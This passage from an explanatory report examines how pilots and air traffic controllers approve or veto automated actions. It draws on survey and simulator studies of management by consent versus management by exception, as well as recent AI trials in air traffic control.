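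Changing the landing runway on the Boeing 757 shows how automation can do more than the pilot asked. When the pilot enters a new runway, the computer deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the approach, because the designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply, but according to Olson, pilots often don't notice that the computer has deleted them. These pilots have consented to the new runway, but not knowingly to losing the restrictions.

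Substantial numbers of pilots said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both. The last answer isn't necessarily a contradiction. A pilot might be able to disconnect an autopilot with a careless touch and still need a long series of entries to make it fly somewhere else. Olson's 2001 paper, citing the 1998 version of the same survey, reports that more than 75 percent of the override problems concerned reprogramming the automation, as opposed to taking manual control. (The percentage is a share of the reported problems, not of the pilots.)

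Pilots cannot always take manual control. In very poor visibility, an instrument landing may demand more precision than a human pilot can manage, so a pilot who dislikes what the automation is doing has to give it new instructions. Pilots also tend to need new instructions when they are already busy. Olson notes that cockpit automation generally reduces workload in cruise, when pilots have little to do, and adds to it during departure and arrival, when they have to enter frequent changes of route and altitude.

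These complaints are another reason for caution about management by exception under time pressure. If the veto window is too short to use, the pilot has to override the automation, and reprogramming it is slowest when the pilot is busy. Pressing a button to veto may be as easy as pressing one to approve, as the window model assumes, but a pilot who rejects a new route still has to find another if the old one won't do. Under management by consent, the pilot can work on the alternative before the aircraft starts to turn.

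*Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts's later survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, found that pilots had about three surprises a year on average, rarely with serious consequences. Fewer than 10 percent of the cases it reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. An average of three a year is hard to reconcile with Olson and Sarter's earlier finding that only 78.2 percent of pilots reported ever having had a surprise. If surprises came at random and equally often to every pilot, about 95 percent would have at least one in a single year. The two surveys probably counted different things as surprises, or some pilots have far more of them than others. Either way, a high percentage of pilots having had a surprise is weak evidence about how dangerous the automation is.

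### Where air traffic controllers draw the line

Air traffic controllers seem to object to automation at about the point where it starts acting without their consent. Bekier, in *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, looked for a "tipping point" between no automation and full automation, and found it where the automation took decision-making away from the controller. Trust and job satisfaction, the usual explanations for accepting automation, accounted for only 4 to 7 percent of the controllers' willingness to accept it.

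Bekier then tested people who were not controllers and found the tipping point at the same level. This makes the finding more robust, but it also means that controllers' knowledge of what goes wrong in a control room can't be the whole reason they object at that point. People may just dislike having a machine decide for them.

Controllers want to hand over some of their tasks. *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology* (Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson, 2011) found that controllers valued automation that removed boring and standardized work while keeping them cognitively challenged. *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control* (Svensson and Peukert, 2022) reports a survey of 113 controllers in Sweden, with an average of about 21 years' experience, and workshops with 35. Several controllers wanted the system to handle inbound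 clearances, which they have to give to every arriving aircraft and which take time they could spend on harder problems.

This fits the airline pilots' willingness to accept management by exception for less critical tasks. It fits less well with the National Research Council's advice to keep human approval for tasks with uncertain results, since the Council's example was sending an instruction to an aircraft. A routine inbound clearance may be predictable enough to justify different treatment, but the controllers' boredom with it doesn't show that, and complacency is a risk with the tasks people most want to hand over.

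The Swedish controllers worried most about becoming a backup for the automation. They expected future systems to increase automation and workload but reduce safety and situation awareness. Some already distrusted their current tools. One said, "It seems to work, but in reality, we make it work." Others said false alerts were so frequent that controllers had become numb to the warnings, and one respondent found it easy to trust the systems too much. The same controller can ignore an alarm because it is usually false and still fail to check other functions because they usually work.

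Controllers in an earlier Swedish survey were more hopeful. Svensson, Lundberg, Forsell and colleagues (2021), in *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety*, report that controllers thought automation would improve safety as long as it worked as expected. Svensson and Peukert, however, write that controllers in the same survey predicted a fall in safety. The two accounts may differ because only the first assumes working automation, and the controllers' fears were largely about having to take over when it fails. In both surveys, controllers were predicting the effects of systems they had not yet used.

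Controllers' preferences about particular decisions may not be very stable either. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* describes an experiment in which controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own earlier solutions.

### Opinions about AI in the cockpit

More recent surveys ask about artificial intelligence, but they don't ask about the choice between consent and exception as directly as Olson and Sarter did. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) surveyed 231 aviation professionals in January 2024, according to Sampson (2025) in *Aviation industry cautiously optimistic about AI, finds EASA survey*. Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for eight hypothetical uses of AI at an average of 4.4 on a seven-point scale, as EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* reports. Sampson's headline calls this cautious optimism, while the full results, which Berlenga (2025)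 presents in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, describe people without a very clear or certain opinion. The average is close to the middle of the scale, which supports the second description better.

Two thirds of the respondents rejected at least one of the eight uses, but if each of them had rejected only one, an average of only about 8 percent of all respondents would have rejected each use. The uses also differed greatly. One was AI support for pilots in a go-around, when an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away, while others included monitoring workers' physiological data and assigning airlines to airport terminals. The reasons for rejecting AI included a need for human oversight and control, privacy, threats to jobs and doubts about how well the systems would perform. A designer therefore can't use the overall average to determine whether pilots would accept a timed veto during a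 go-around.

Pilots' organizations take a much firmer position. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper from the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), calls for AI systems to "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome." The pilot would choose among the options, if any were acceptable, and start the action. The AI would also have to show how it selected the options and how confident it was in them. The pilot would have to be able to override any automation that used the AI's output. Like Billings, the associations base their case on the pilot's responsibility for the outcome.

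This is stricter than management by consent as Billings defined it, since a computer that proposed a single descent and waited for approval would not be presenting options. Having to choose may keep a pilot more involved than pressing one button, but it may also take longer, and a pilot in a hurry can accept the first option on a list as carelessly as the only one. The position paper is also a negotiating document from bodies that represent pilots' interests, and it includes a request for compensation when companies use pilots' data to build AI, so it doesn't measure what individual pilots would choose in a particular situation. Applied literally, its rule would require a pilot to start every action, even the minor ones that busy pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey were more willing to leave to the automation.

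## Flight simulator experiments on approving machine actions

The pilots in the survey wanted management by consent because it would keep them in control. That depends on how well they check what they approve, which Olson and Sarter tested in a simulator. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have caught before letting the automation go ahead.

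The clearances arrived by data link, which sends controllers' instructions to the cockpit as digital messages instead of by voice radio. With "gating," the clearance loads automatically into the flight management computer and the autopilot's control panel. Without gating, the pilot reads the message and enters the new route or altitude by hand. Either way, the pilot must approve the clearance before the aircraft flies it. In the conference paper on this research, Olson and Sarter list gating among the factors they examined, along with time pressure, the type of conflict, and whether the display showed clearances as text or graphics.

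The planted conflicts were of the two kinds that the survey had suggested. In a goal conflict, the clearance might tell the pilot to exceed a speed limit, or to "descend" to 15,000 feet when the aircraft is at 12,000. In an implementation conflict, the automation might load a new route without its speed restriction, delete altitude restrictions after a change of runway, or descend much more steeply than the pilot wanted. (The speed limit, the missing restriction and the steep descent are illustrations, and not necessarily what the pilots in the simulator met.)

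The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly on conflicts in how the automation carried out a clearance, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Management by consent has a serious problem when the automation adds an action of its own, because the message the pilot reads may contain no error. The pilot can correctly judge that the clearance is sensible and still approve something harmful. An impossible altitude is easier to catch, since the pilot can read the message carefully and compare it with the altimeter.

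Pilots in service may well miss a larger share of such conflicts than these pilots did. Someone who has found a problem in each of the first two descents will probably look for one in the third, whereas an airline pilot may approve hundreds of harmless clearances in a row. But a mistake in a simulator hurts nobody, so some pilots may have been less careful than usual. The experiment is good evidence that consent often isn't informed. It had no condition in which silence meant yes, so it doesn't show whether the same pilots would have done better or worse with a veto, though a pilot who overlooks a deleted restriction when asked to approve a change seems unlikely to notice it when nobody asks.

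*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation on the same research, also found that pilots missed more conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The first result makes sense because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The second is the opposite of what one would expect from automation bias. Perhaps pilots who distrust automation use it less and so learn less about how it behaves, but that is a guess.

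Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were less likely to detect inappropriate behavior by the data-link system than pilots with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet seen enough on the job to make up for it. This finding is tentative because there were only 30 pilots to divide into groups by experience.

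### Why pilots miss what they don't expect

Pilots of older aircraft learned to scan all their main instruments in turn. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved toward checking particular displays to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This is a reasonable way to save effort, and it works when the automation fails to do something the pilot expects. If the pilot has selected a new runway and the screen still shows the old one, the pilot notices and investigates.

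This kind of check does not catch an extra action. The pilot sees the new runway on the screen, as expected, and moves on. The altitude restrictions have also disappeared from another part of the flight plan, but the pilot had no reason to expect that change or to look there.

The system could still help the pilot by drawing attention to the deletion, but in practice the feedback is weak. The flight management computer holds far more data than its small screen can show at once, so pilots have to realize that they need a piece of information and remember which page it is on. Olson reports that nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened a page containing the information they needed to detect one error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

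Crews run into the same trouble on real flights. ASRS, the NASA system that collects incident reports from pilots and others in aviation, warned in a bulletin that runway changes can drop altitude restrictions, and included accounts from two A320 crews and a 757 crew. The crew of an MD-90 learned that changing the departure runway could also delete part of the programmed route. In the bulletin, ASRS advised crews to check every waypoint and crossing restriction after changing any part of a route. The advice is sound, but crews who follow it must check many unchanged items to find a single change.

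In *By the Book*, Bhana (2010) asked US airline pilots how often they deliberately checked that the altitude restrictions were still there after a runway change or similar event. The average answer was 5.11 on a six-point scale, where 5 meant 61 to 85 percent of the time and 6 meant more than that. A related question asked whether they checked the automation's mode, which determines how it will fly the descent. Of the 276 pilots who answered, 54 percent chose the top category, and about 15 percent said they checked less than half the time. These results are compatible with the poor results in the simulator, because they are pilots' own estimates and the survey wording included a reminder of what to check, which the cockpit often doesn't provide.

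### Entering a clearance by hand

When clearances loaded automatically, the pilots in Olson's study knew less about the current state of their aircraft. They were less likely to notice that a clearance to descend named an altitude above them. After they accepted it, the aircraft began to climb. Because they did not know their current altitude, they were slow to intervene or did the wrong thing, such as troubleshooting the autopilot because they thought it was faulty, when it was carrying out the clearance they had approved.

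A missed conflict can therefore also make the later override harder. A pilot who knows that the clearance was wrong can stop the climb at once, but one who believes it was right has to find another explanation for the climb and may look for a mechanical fault first.

An earlier experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests the opposite. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, had nine airline pilots each fly ten arrivals in a simplified simulator. Each arrival included five clearance changes, two of them wrong. One sent the aircraft into bad weather, and the other contained a routing error, such as telling the pilot to expect a runway that existed at a nearby airport but not at the destination. The pilots caught 64 percent of the routing errors when the computer loaded the clearance automatically and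 42 percent when they had to type it in.

This comparison covers only 52 routing errors, and the difference was not statistically significant. The simulator's keyboard also had a different layout from a real one, which may have made typing more distracting than it is in an aircraft. Still, Hahn and Hansman's explanation is plausible, because typing took much longer and occupied pilots with names and numbers when they could have been considering where the new route would take them.

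The results of both experiments may be right, because entering an altitude is very different from entering a route. To set a new altitude by hand, the pilot usually turns a knob until the right number appears. Having to turn it up for a supposed descent is a strong hint that something is wrong. Typing a list of waypoints gives the pilot much less of a hint that they lead into a thunderstorm.

A later NASA experiment fits this interpretation. In *Flight Deck Procedural Guidelines for Datalink Trajectory Negotiation*, Mueller and Lozito describe a Boeing 747-400 simulator in which new routes could load automatically but pilots set new altitudes by hand on the autopilot's control panel. Six crews each received two or three clearances that could not be right, including instructions to climb to a lower altitude or descend to a higher one. They caught every impossible altitude, and the only error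 they missed was in a route. A crew had asked to deviate left around some weather, and the reply approved a deviation to the right. The crew didn't notice and flew left as planned.

That experiment included few impossible altitudes, and the crews were in cruise, with two pilots to examine each message and little time pressure. It doesn't prove that turning the knob protected them. But it suggests that a designer who wants to remove manual work should ask what each task makes the pilot look at, instead of treating all manual work as either a nuisance or a safeguard.

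### Routes that a computer suggests

In these experiments, air traffic control gave the instructions and the automation carried them out. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied a case in which a computer generated the plan. Thirty airline pilots used a program to choose a new route in flight, for instance when storms lay across the planned one.

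Layton and colleagues divided the pilots into three groups of ten. The first group could only sketch routes on a map, one waypoint after another, while the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The second group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The third group had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route by itself as soon as it detected a problem with the original. Each pilot worked through the same four cases and could reject anything the computer proposed.

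In one case, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked the route, and all 30 pilots decided to go around it to the north. The computer's route turned back toward the destination quite close to the storm's forecast position. Nine of the ten pilots who could ask for a route chose this one, as did nine of the ten who received it automatically. Only two of the ten who had to sketch their own route chose it, and six of that group stayed farther from the storm.

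Layton and colleagues thought it shallow to conclude that the pilots with more help trusted the computer too much. Pilots who sketched routes had to zoom in on the map to choose the next leg, and at one waypoint that meant looking at how near the storm would be. Several of them then considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes looked at the finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine. Layton and colleagues had not foreseen this effect in this case. They admitted that as designers they had thought too little about the uncertainty of the forecast, much like the pilots who received the suggestion automatically.

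Pilots who had the computer's help also looked at fewer alternatives. One in ten of them examined more than one specific route in detail, compared with six in ten of those who sketched. This is relevant to the demand by pilots' associations that AI present options and never a fixed outcome. The pilots in this experiment could explore other routes, but few did so once they had an acceptable one.

None of the routes in that case was bad. In another case, the computer was clearly useful. A storm again blocked the way, and the southern detour looked better because the storm was smaller on that side, but it had headwinds. All ten pilots who automatically received a suggestion went north, and so did nine of the ten who could ask for one. Four of the ten who sketched went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the ten who sketched hadn't looked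 at the wind map.

For another case, the researchers deliberately chose a situation the program would get wrong. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, and on a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio it automatically suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms. Storms in that region can grow quickly, and these two might have joined with the aircraft between them. To find the alternative farther west, pilots had to relax the limits on turbulence and rain or sketch their own route. In a summary of the research, Olson writes that pilots often followed risky suggestions from the program.

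These pilots had the weather in front of them, unlike those who missed a deletion on a page they never opened, but no step in their work made them examine the dangerous part of the plan. The experiment suggests that approving a finished plan is a different task from making one, and that a pilot may be good at making plans but less good at approving them. It doesn't show that pilots are better off without suggestions, since caution led the pilots who sketched to choose some poor routes.

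### How long approval takes

Mueller and Lozito were mainly interested in how long crews need to answer a clearance sent by data link, but their procedures also give an idea of what a proper check involves. In one version, a pilot reads the message aloud and loads the new route but does not yet accept the message. The other pilot looks for gaps in the route and reads out any altitude restriction, then examines the whole route on the map. When both are satisfied, one accepts the message and the other tells the computer to execute the route.

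In the simulation with six crews, the median time to reply was 34 seconds for a change of radio frequency, 41 for a simple clearance to descend, 51 for one to climb, and 64 for a new route with several waypoints. Most of these crews also printed each message so that both pilots could read it silently. Compared with procedures without printing, this added as much as 12 seconds to the median for changes of altitude and 18 for changes of route.

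Hurrying the crew doesn't necessarily make approval faster. *Re-examination of Mixed media Communication*, a NASA study, found that when messages followed each other closely, pilots took longer to respond and went back to earlier data-link messages more often.

These times are useful for setting a veto window. A 30-second window would close before most crews had replied even to a change of frequency. Two minutes would be enough for nearly all of them. Of 102 clearances, many of them deliberately objectionable, only two took longer to answer. The simple formula for the best window assumed that checking times follow an exponential distribution. With a median of about a minute, that would leave roughly a quarter of the replies outstanding after two minutes. Real reply times are evidently much less spread out, so shortening a window by even half a minute could cut off a large share of the checks.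 The times include pressing the buttons, and a pilot under management by exception would save some of that time.

Crews that replied within two minutes did not always make good decisions. Mueller and Lozito designed three quarters of the clearances to be objectionable. Some required a turn of 50 to 90 degrees away from the planned route, which would normally waste a lot of fuel, but crews rejected only 26 percent of these. One crew flying to Frankfurt accepted a detour without noticing it was so long that the aircraft could no longer get there. No crew rejected a descent rate, even 3,000 feet per minute, which would have been unpleasant for the passengers.

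The crews had noticed many of these problems. They later said they were concerned about the large turns but assumed there was an urgent reason for them, and they gave controllers the same benefit of the doubt about steep descents. This is often sensible, because a controller can see traffic that the pilots can't. But it means pilots may approve an action they dislike because they can't judge the reasons for it. Some messages included a reason, such as traffic or restricted airspace. Pilots said they wanted reasons, but including one made no difference to how often they accepted the action.

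Mueller and Lozito doubted that pilots would remain so tolerant if an automated system on the ground regularly sent such clearances. They may be right, but the crews deferred because they did not know what information the sender had, and that would still be true if the sender were a computer.

### Showing pilots what they are approving

Graphics can make a dangerous action much easier to recognize when they show the action and the danger on the same screen. In Hahn and Hansman's experiment, graphical clearances drew the new route on the map that also showed the weather radar, and pilots immediately recognized every clearance into bad weather. They immediately recognized only 52 percent with text and 56 percent with voice, though they caught nearly all the rest before they finished handling the clearance. For weather and routing errors together, pilots eventually caught 91 percent with graphics,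 78 percent with text and 76 percent with voice, but with so few errors these differences were not statistically significant.

The same pilots complained that runway changes and altitude restrictions were hard to make out in the graphical version. These details matter because a runway change can delete altitude restrictions from a 757's descent. A map seen from above would still show the aircraft flying over the right places, but give little sign that it might be at the wrong height. Hahn and Hansman recommended combining graphics with text. Olson expected vertical displays, which show the flight path from the side, to help somewhat.

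A side view would help only if the pilot looked at it and remembered the previous path. It might be better for the computer to list the restrictions it is about to delete and ask the pilot to approve the deletion along with the runway. The extra action would then be part of the proposal, and the pilot wouldn't need to predict it. The list would have to be short, because including every trivial change to the estimated fuel and arrival times would make it another cluttered page.

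Olson cites research in which the second crew member caught relatively few errors, because both pilots had much the same understanding of the situation and the automation. Having each pilot read a printed message separately might make their checks more independent. Several airlines do print messages, but they do it because part of a clearance can be on a second page of the computer's screen. A crew over the ocean once missed such a page and flew at the wrong altitude. Mueller and Lozito measured how long printing takes but didn't compare how many errors crews caught with and without it.

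Reading the clearance back to the controller had no consistent effect in Hahn and Hansman's experiment. It seemed to help pilots catch routing errors when the computer loaded the route and to hinder them when they typed it in themselves, but there were too few errors to be sure of either effect. Repeating a clearance word for word mostly tests whether the pilot received it correctly, and a pilot can do that without thinking about where the aircraft will go.

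Layton and colleagues' results suggest a check closer to the decision itself. The pilots who sketched were more cautious because choosing the next leg made them look closely at the edge of the storm. A program could still find the fuel-efficient route, but before the pilot approves it, the program could zoom in on the leg closest to the storm and show where the aircraft would be if the forecast were wrong.

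## Experiments with air traffic controllers

An air traffic controller may handle a dozen or more aircraft, whose crews each know only part of the traffic situation, whereas the pilots in the simulators handled only one. Free flight, which planners were considering when Olson and Sarter surveyed pilots, would have freed controllers from much of the work of directing aircraft.

Airliners mostly followed airways, which are fixed routes between cities and other waypoints, and controllers kept them apart by giving each one instructions. One proposal was to let crews choose their own paths, which would spread the traffic out. Satellite navigation, digital messages and electronic alert zones around each aircraft would let crews do more to avoid other aircraft themselves. RTCA, a US aviation advisory body, published a detailed version of the proposal in 1995. Controllers would step in only if a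 maneuver might interfere with other aircraft, if traffic became too dense for flexible routes, or if safety required restrictions.

This is management by exception, but the controller supervises other people as well as machines. A crew may also turn or climb without announcing it first, so the controller has no chance to veto the maneuver before it begins.

### A radio failure under future rules

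Dekker and Woods wanted to know what the controller's new job would involve while there was still time to influence its design. Since free flight didn't exist yet, they invented incidents that could happen under it and asked working professionals to deal with them. The study they describe in most detail had six participants: four controllers averaging almost 14 years' experience, an airline pilot, and a dispatcher, who plans and follows an airline's flights from the ground. The researchers taught them the new rules from mock pages of future handbooks, then gathered them around one radar picture and briefed them as a controller briefs the next shift.

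The picture showed two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft reported that it was starting a climb, and then its transponder, the device that answers radar signals, began sending the code for a radio failure and stopped reporting altitude. The last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one participant pointed out that the aircraft could have reached 37,000 by then. The participants didn't know where it was going either, and disagreed about whether the crew would land at the nearest suitable airport, fly to their destination and hold there until their arrival time, or continue to their home base, where the airline did its maintenance. One controller suggested asking the airline's dispatchers whether engine data showed a climb or a descent, but that would have taken a lot of coordination.

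The participants then discussed what to do about the rush-hour traffic approaching the silent aircraft. One controller proposed taking control of all of it immediately and keeping the aircraft five miles apart. The others protested that suddenly directing so many aircraft would be "a mad scramble," and that five miles might be twice the spacing needed. A milder proposal would have left the crews in charge but had them announce every maneuver in advance so that the controller could veto it. However, a controller busy with an emergency would have had no time to listen to the announcements.

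They next considered taking control of only the aircraft at the front of the stream, which were in the most danger. But the aircraft behind them would still be choosing their own paths, and a controller might bring the two groups into conflict. Warning everyone about the silent aircraft would be easier, but nobody could say what it would do. Finally one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another thought the approaching crews would see the aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays. That was doubtful, because those displays get the other aircraft's altitude from its transponder.

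### Too early or too late

The controllers had to choose when to intervene, how broadly (how many aircraft to take over) and how deeply (how much freedom to take from each crew). They did not agree on any of these, partly because each choice limits the others. Early on, a controller can't tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so an early intervention has to include many of them. Such an intervention slows traffic and overloads the controller, and crews who don't know about the larger problem may resist it. If the controller waits, it becomes clearer which aircraft are in danger, but by then there may be time to give detailed instructions to only a few of them. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind, because intervention is hard to justify early and hard to carry out late. They found the same links between the choices in other invented incidents, involving turbulence, thunderstorms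 and loss of cabin pressure.

This adds something to the window model, in which a veto works equally well until the window closes. The controllers' options were getting worse while they were still gathering evidence. Suppose that recognizing an exception takes τ minutes on average, with exponentially distributed times as before. Suppose also that the share of the harm an intervention can still prevent decays exponentially, to about 37 percent after T minutes. A controller who intervenes immediately on recognizing the exception then prevents, on average, this share of the harm:

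T/(T + τ)

The controller prevents half the harm if T equals τ, and 80 percent if T is four times τ. A controller who intervenes on weaker evidence effectively shortens τ, but will also take over more aircraft that would have been fine. The formula doesn't account for these unnecessary interventions.

Controllers may find it hard to learn from experience when to intervene. According to Dekker and Woods, a late intervention that ends in a close call makes people intervene earlier the next time. But an early intervention removes any evidence of whether it was necessary, so people may gradually go back to waiting. Supervisors in automated steel mills had a related problem in the 1970s. They were unsure how their actions would interfere with the machine's attempts to correct a fault, and often let the fault get worse.

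Four controllers discussing a static picture can't show how often any of this would happen. The researchers set no time limit because they wanted the participants to consider as many complications as possible, so it isn't surprising that every proposal met with objections. A controller working alone under time pressure would probably have settled on a plan, though perhaps a bad one. The study also didn't compare these rules with conventional control, under which an aircraft without a radio is a serious problem too. Dekker and Woods say that training and experience can't remove the dilemma, but their participants had only just learned the rules. The study is much better evidence that the three choices depend on one another, which takes few participants to establish.

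One obvious remedy is a computer that raises an alarm when aircraft get too close or traffic gets too dense. Dekker and Woods object that this only moves the decision into the machine, because somebody still has to set the threshold. If the alarm sounds late, the controller takes over a situation that is already deteriorating. If it sounds early, it flags conflicts that a controller who knows the context wouldn't worry about. Either way, all the work shifts from the machine to the controller when the alarm sounds. They are right that no threshold removes the dilemma, but wrong to conclude that alarms do nothing to ease it. A well-chosen threshold could still lead to fewer mistakes than having a controller watch dozens of aircraft unaided.

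They would prefer a machine that reports increasing difficulty before it fails. For example, a program that keeps aircraft apart might show that it has two ways left to separate a pair, down from ten five minutes earlier. The controller could then ask about the problem and perhaps make a small correction instead of taking over completely. In one of the incidents, controllers thought it would be easier to tell all aircraft which area to avoid than to direct each one around it.

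Dekker and Woods didn't test this design, which depends on the machine detecting when it is in difficulty. Layton and colleagues' flight-planning program treated forecasts as certain, so it would not have reported any difficulty when it suggested a route between two growing storms.

### Computers that keep aircraft apart

Free flight made crews responsible for more of the separation between aircraft. NASA's Thomas Prevot and colleagues simulated a different arrangement, in which automation separated most of the traffic and controllers handled the exceptions. The controllers in Dekker and Woods's study had to guess what each crew intended, which isn't necessary when a computer plans the aircraft's paths. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) cites a 2012 paper by Prevot's group when discussing the expectation that fewer people will handle more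 traffic in larger airspaces.

Dekker and Woods were concerned about the rare case in which somebody has to step in, so good average performance in dense traffic wouldn't fully answer them. If an aircraft's radio fails and it leaves its planned path, the computer can no longer predict where it will go either, and the controller has to deal with it among more aircraft than before. More automation doesn't always improve overall performance. De Rooij also cites a 2016 study by Martin and colleagues in which full automation of air traffic control performed worse than an intermediate level involving both human and machine.

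### Refusing one's own solution

People can also stop an action that should have gone ahead. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes what appears to be the TU Delft experiment in which controllers were shown replays of their own solutions, but it counts 64 refusals out of 256 instead of 61.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios, each containing one planned conflict between two aircraft. Two weeks after the last session, they began working with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advice repeated their own earlier solutions, and the other half was a colleague's different solution, which also worked. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said afterward that they hadn't recognized the replays.

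The experiment tested both management by consent and management by exception, with a 15-second window. The researchers detected no difference between the two and pooled the results. The window model predicts no difference when operators nearly always decide in time. These controllers took five or six seconds on average and seldom let the window run out.

The controllers accepted 75 percent of their own solutions and 57 percent of their colleagues', and they responded about a second faster to their own. The results combine management by consent and management by exception, so the refusals aren't a weakness specific to consent. In the window model's earlier example, if the operator blocked a quarter of the correct actions they checked instead of none, the average loss would rise by about 1.4 per action under either arrangement.

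These refusals were less harmful than one would expect from that calculation, because the controllers could give their own instructions instead. The researchers had also told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to find the solutions they preferred. The refusals therefore mostly created extra work. In a system with less time for a second solution, the same refusals would be more dangerous.

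Westin's later studies give some idea of why controllers refused. In one, five controllers received advice that supposedly came from a computer or from another controller. They said they preferred the human adviser, but the source had little effect on what they accepted. They also sometimes accepted advice they disagreed with, much as Mueller and Lozito's crews accepted clearances they had concerns about.

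In another study, controllers who faced the same conflict four times usually repeated the general plan, such as which aircraft should pass behind the other, but were less consistent about whether to turn it left or right and by how much. A controller who refuses an exact replay of their own solution may therefore be objecting to a detail that varies from day to day. The surrounding traffic may also have differed, because the controllers had been directing other aircraft before the advice appeared. Controllers refused 43 percent of their colleagues' solutions, but since they also refused 25 percent of their own, more than half of the refusals of colleagues' solutions may have had little to do with whose solution it was.

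Controllers accepted 75 percent of the advice in the more complex traffic and 57 percent in the simpler traffic. Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from evaluating it fully, which would make some of these approvals perfunctory. But they also agreed more with the advice in complex traffic, so they may have found it more useful. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because all the advice worked. It would have had to include some bad advice to show whether busy controllers still catch it.

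Designers could reduce needless refusals by making a program solve conflicts as the individual controller would. In an experiment with nine trainees, Westin again found slightly higher acceptance of advice that matched the trainee's own solutions. But controllers may also accept familiar advice more easily when it is wrong. Westin warns that such systems can affect trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform.

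### Giving whole flights to the computer

De Rooij doubts that either management by consent or management by exception is the right way to handle complicated flights, because checking a computer's solution can take as long as finding one. A display that shows which instructions would cause a conflict and leaves the choice to the controller may work better. The computer could point out when the controller's choice is much worse than an available alternative, but controllers might come to rely on it to catch their errors.

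For simple flights, de Rooij would let the computer do the whole job. Eurocontrol's Maastricht center is developing such a system, called ARGOS. The center controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, and handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025 (EUROCONTROL, 2026). Hendrickx explains in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* that the center chose to fully automate basic traffic first and then gradually extend full automation to other flights. It hopes to skip a stage in which computers make most of the decisions for every flight and people only monitor them.

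Dividing flights between controllers and a computer can keep controllers involved, because they still have flights to direct. But the two groups of aircraft share the same airspace. In de Rooij's first experiment, six professional controllers could hand over any flights they liked to a computer. They mostly ignored its suggestions about which flights to hand over, and often took flights back just to send them on a more direct route, an instruction the computer couldn't give. Computer-controlled flights were shown in blue, and one controller missed a conflict with one of them because it came out of "a sea of blue aircraft."

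In a later experiment, De Rooij tried to reduce conflicts between flights controlled by the computer and flights controlled by people. The computer controlled half of the flights, and De Rooij compared two ways of choosing them. The first was based on traffic flow, and the second kept flights that were likely to interact under the same controller, human or computer. The second method led to fewer conflicts between the two groups. Controllers preferred it and reported less workload, though uneven traffic in the last five minutes may explain part of the difference in workload. Flights were also slightly more efficient. However, only three of the 14 controllers who rated their trust in the automation reported more than moderate trust.

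The controllers looked less at the flights under computer control, which is useful if the computer is handling them well. In one scenario, an automated flight failed to carry out a climb. Most controllers were surprised and didn't immediately know whether the automation, the pilot or the simulator was at fault. De Rooij hadn't planned this failure and didn't measure how they responded. Still, it is the kind of problem Dekker and Woods described, because the controller has to work out what has gone wrong before knowing what to do.

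The experiments left out most of what might force a controller to take over, including bad weather, emergencies and requests from pilots. De Rooij also assumed that the automation wouldn't fail. The results are therefore more useful for choosing which flights to automate than for judging how well people would handle exceptions. Almost all the controllers said they should be able to take back any flight. This would let them override the computer, but it might still act without warning them first.

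### Operational trials by 2026

EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* presents the Maastricht system as a vision for the next generation of air traffic control. The system would propose the best solutions to controllers and carry them out itself under certain conditions, such as at night. Starting at night makes sense if there are fewer aircraft to keep apart, but a controller with little to do may be slower to notice a problem. De Rooij saw many obstacles to full operation in 2025 and didn't expect a computer to get full authority over flights soon, though it seemed plausible for specific flights within a decade or two.

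German researchers have also tried dividing work between human and digital controllers in simulations. *KI-Einsatz könnte Flugsicherung effizienter machen* (2026), a June news report, says the German Aerospace Center found that the two could share tasks efficiently.

The US Federal Aviation Administration planned to launch an AI-based air traffic tool in Washington, DC, in the fall of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive as soon as next week*. *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) reports on the tool and its maker, Air Space Intelligence. The launch doesn't necessarily test management by consent or by exception, because an "AI-based" tool might only forecast congestion, or it might propose or issue instructions.

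Britain's Project Bluebird bears more directly on whether a computer can do a controller's job. NATS, the country's main air traffic service, is working on it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes the aim as competent AI agents that have learned from real traffic scenarios. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes the project's tests, which are based on the basic course that NATS gives trainee controllers.

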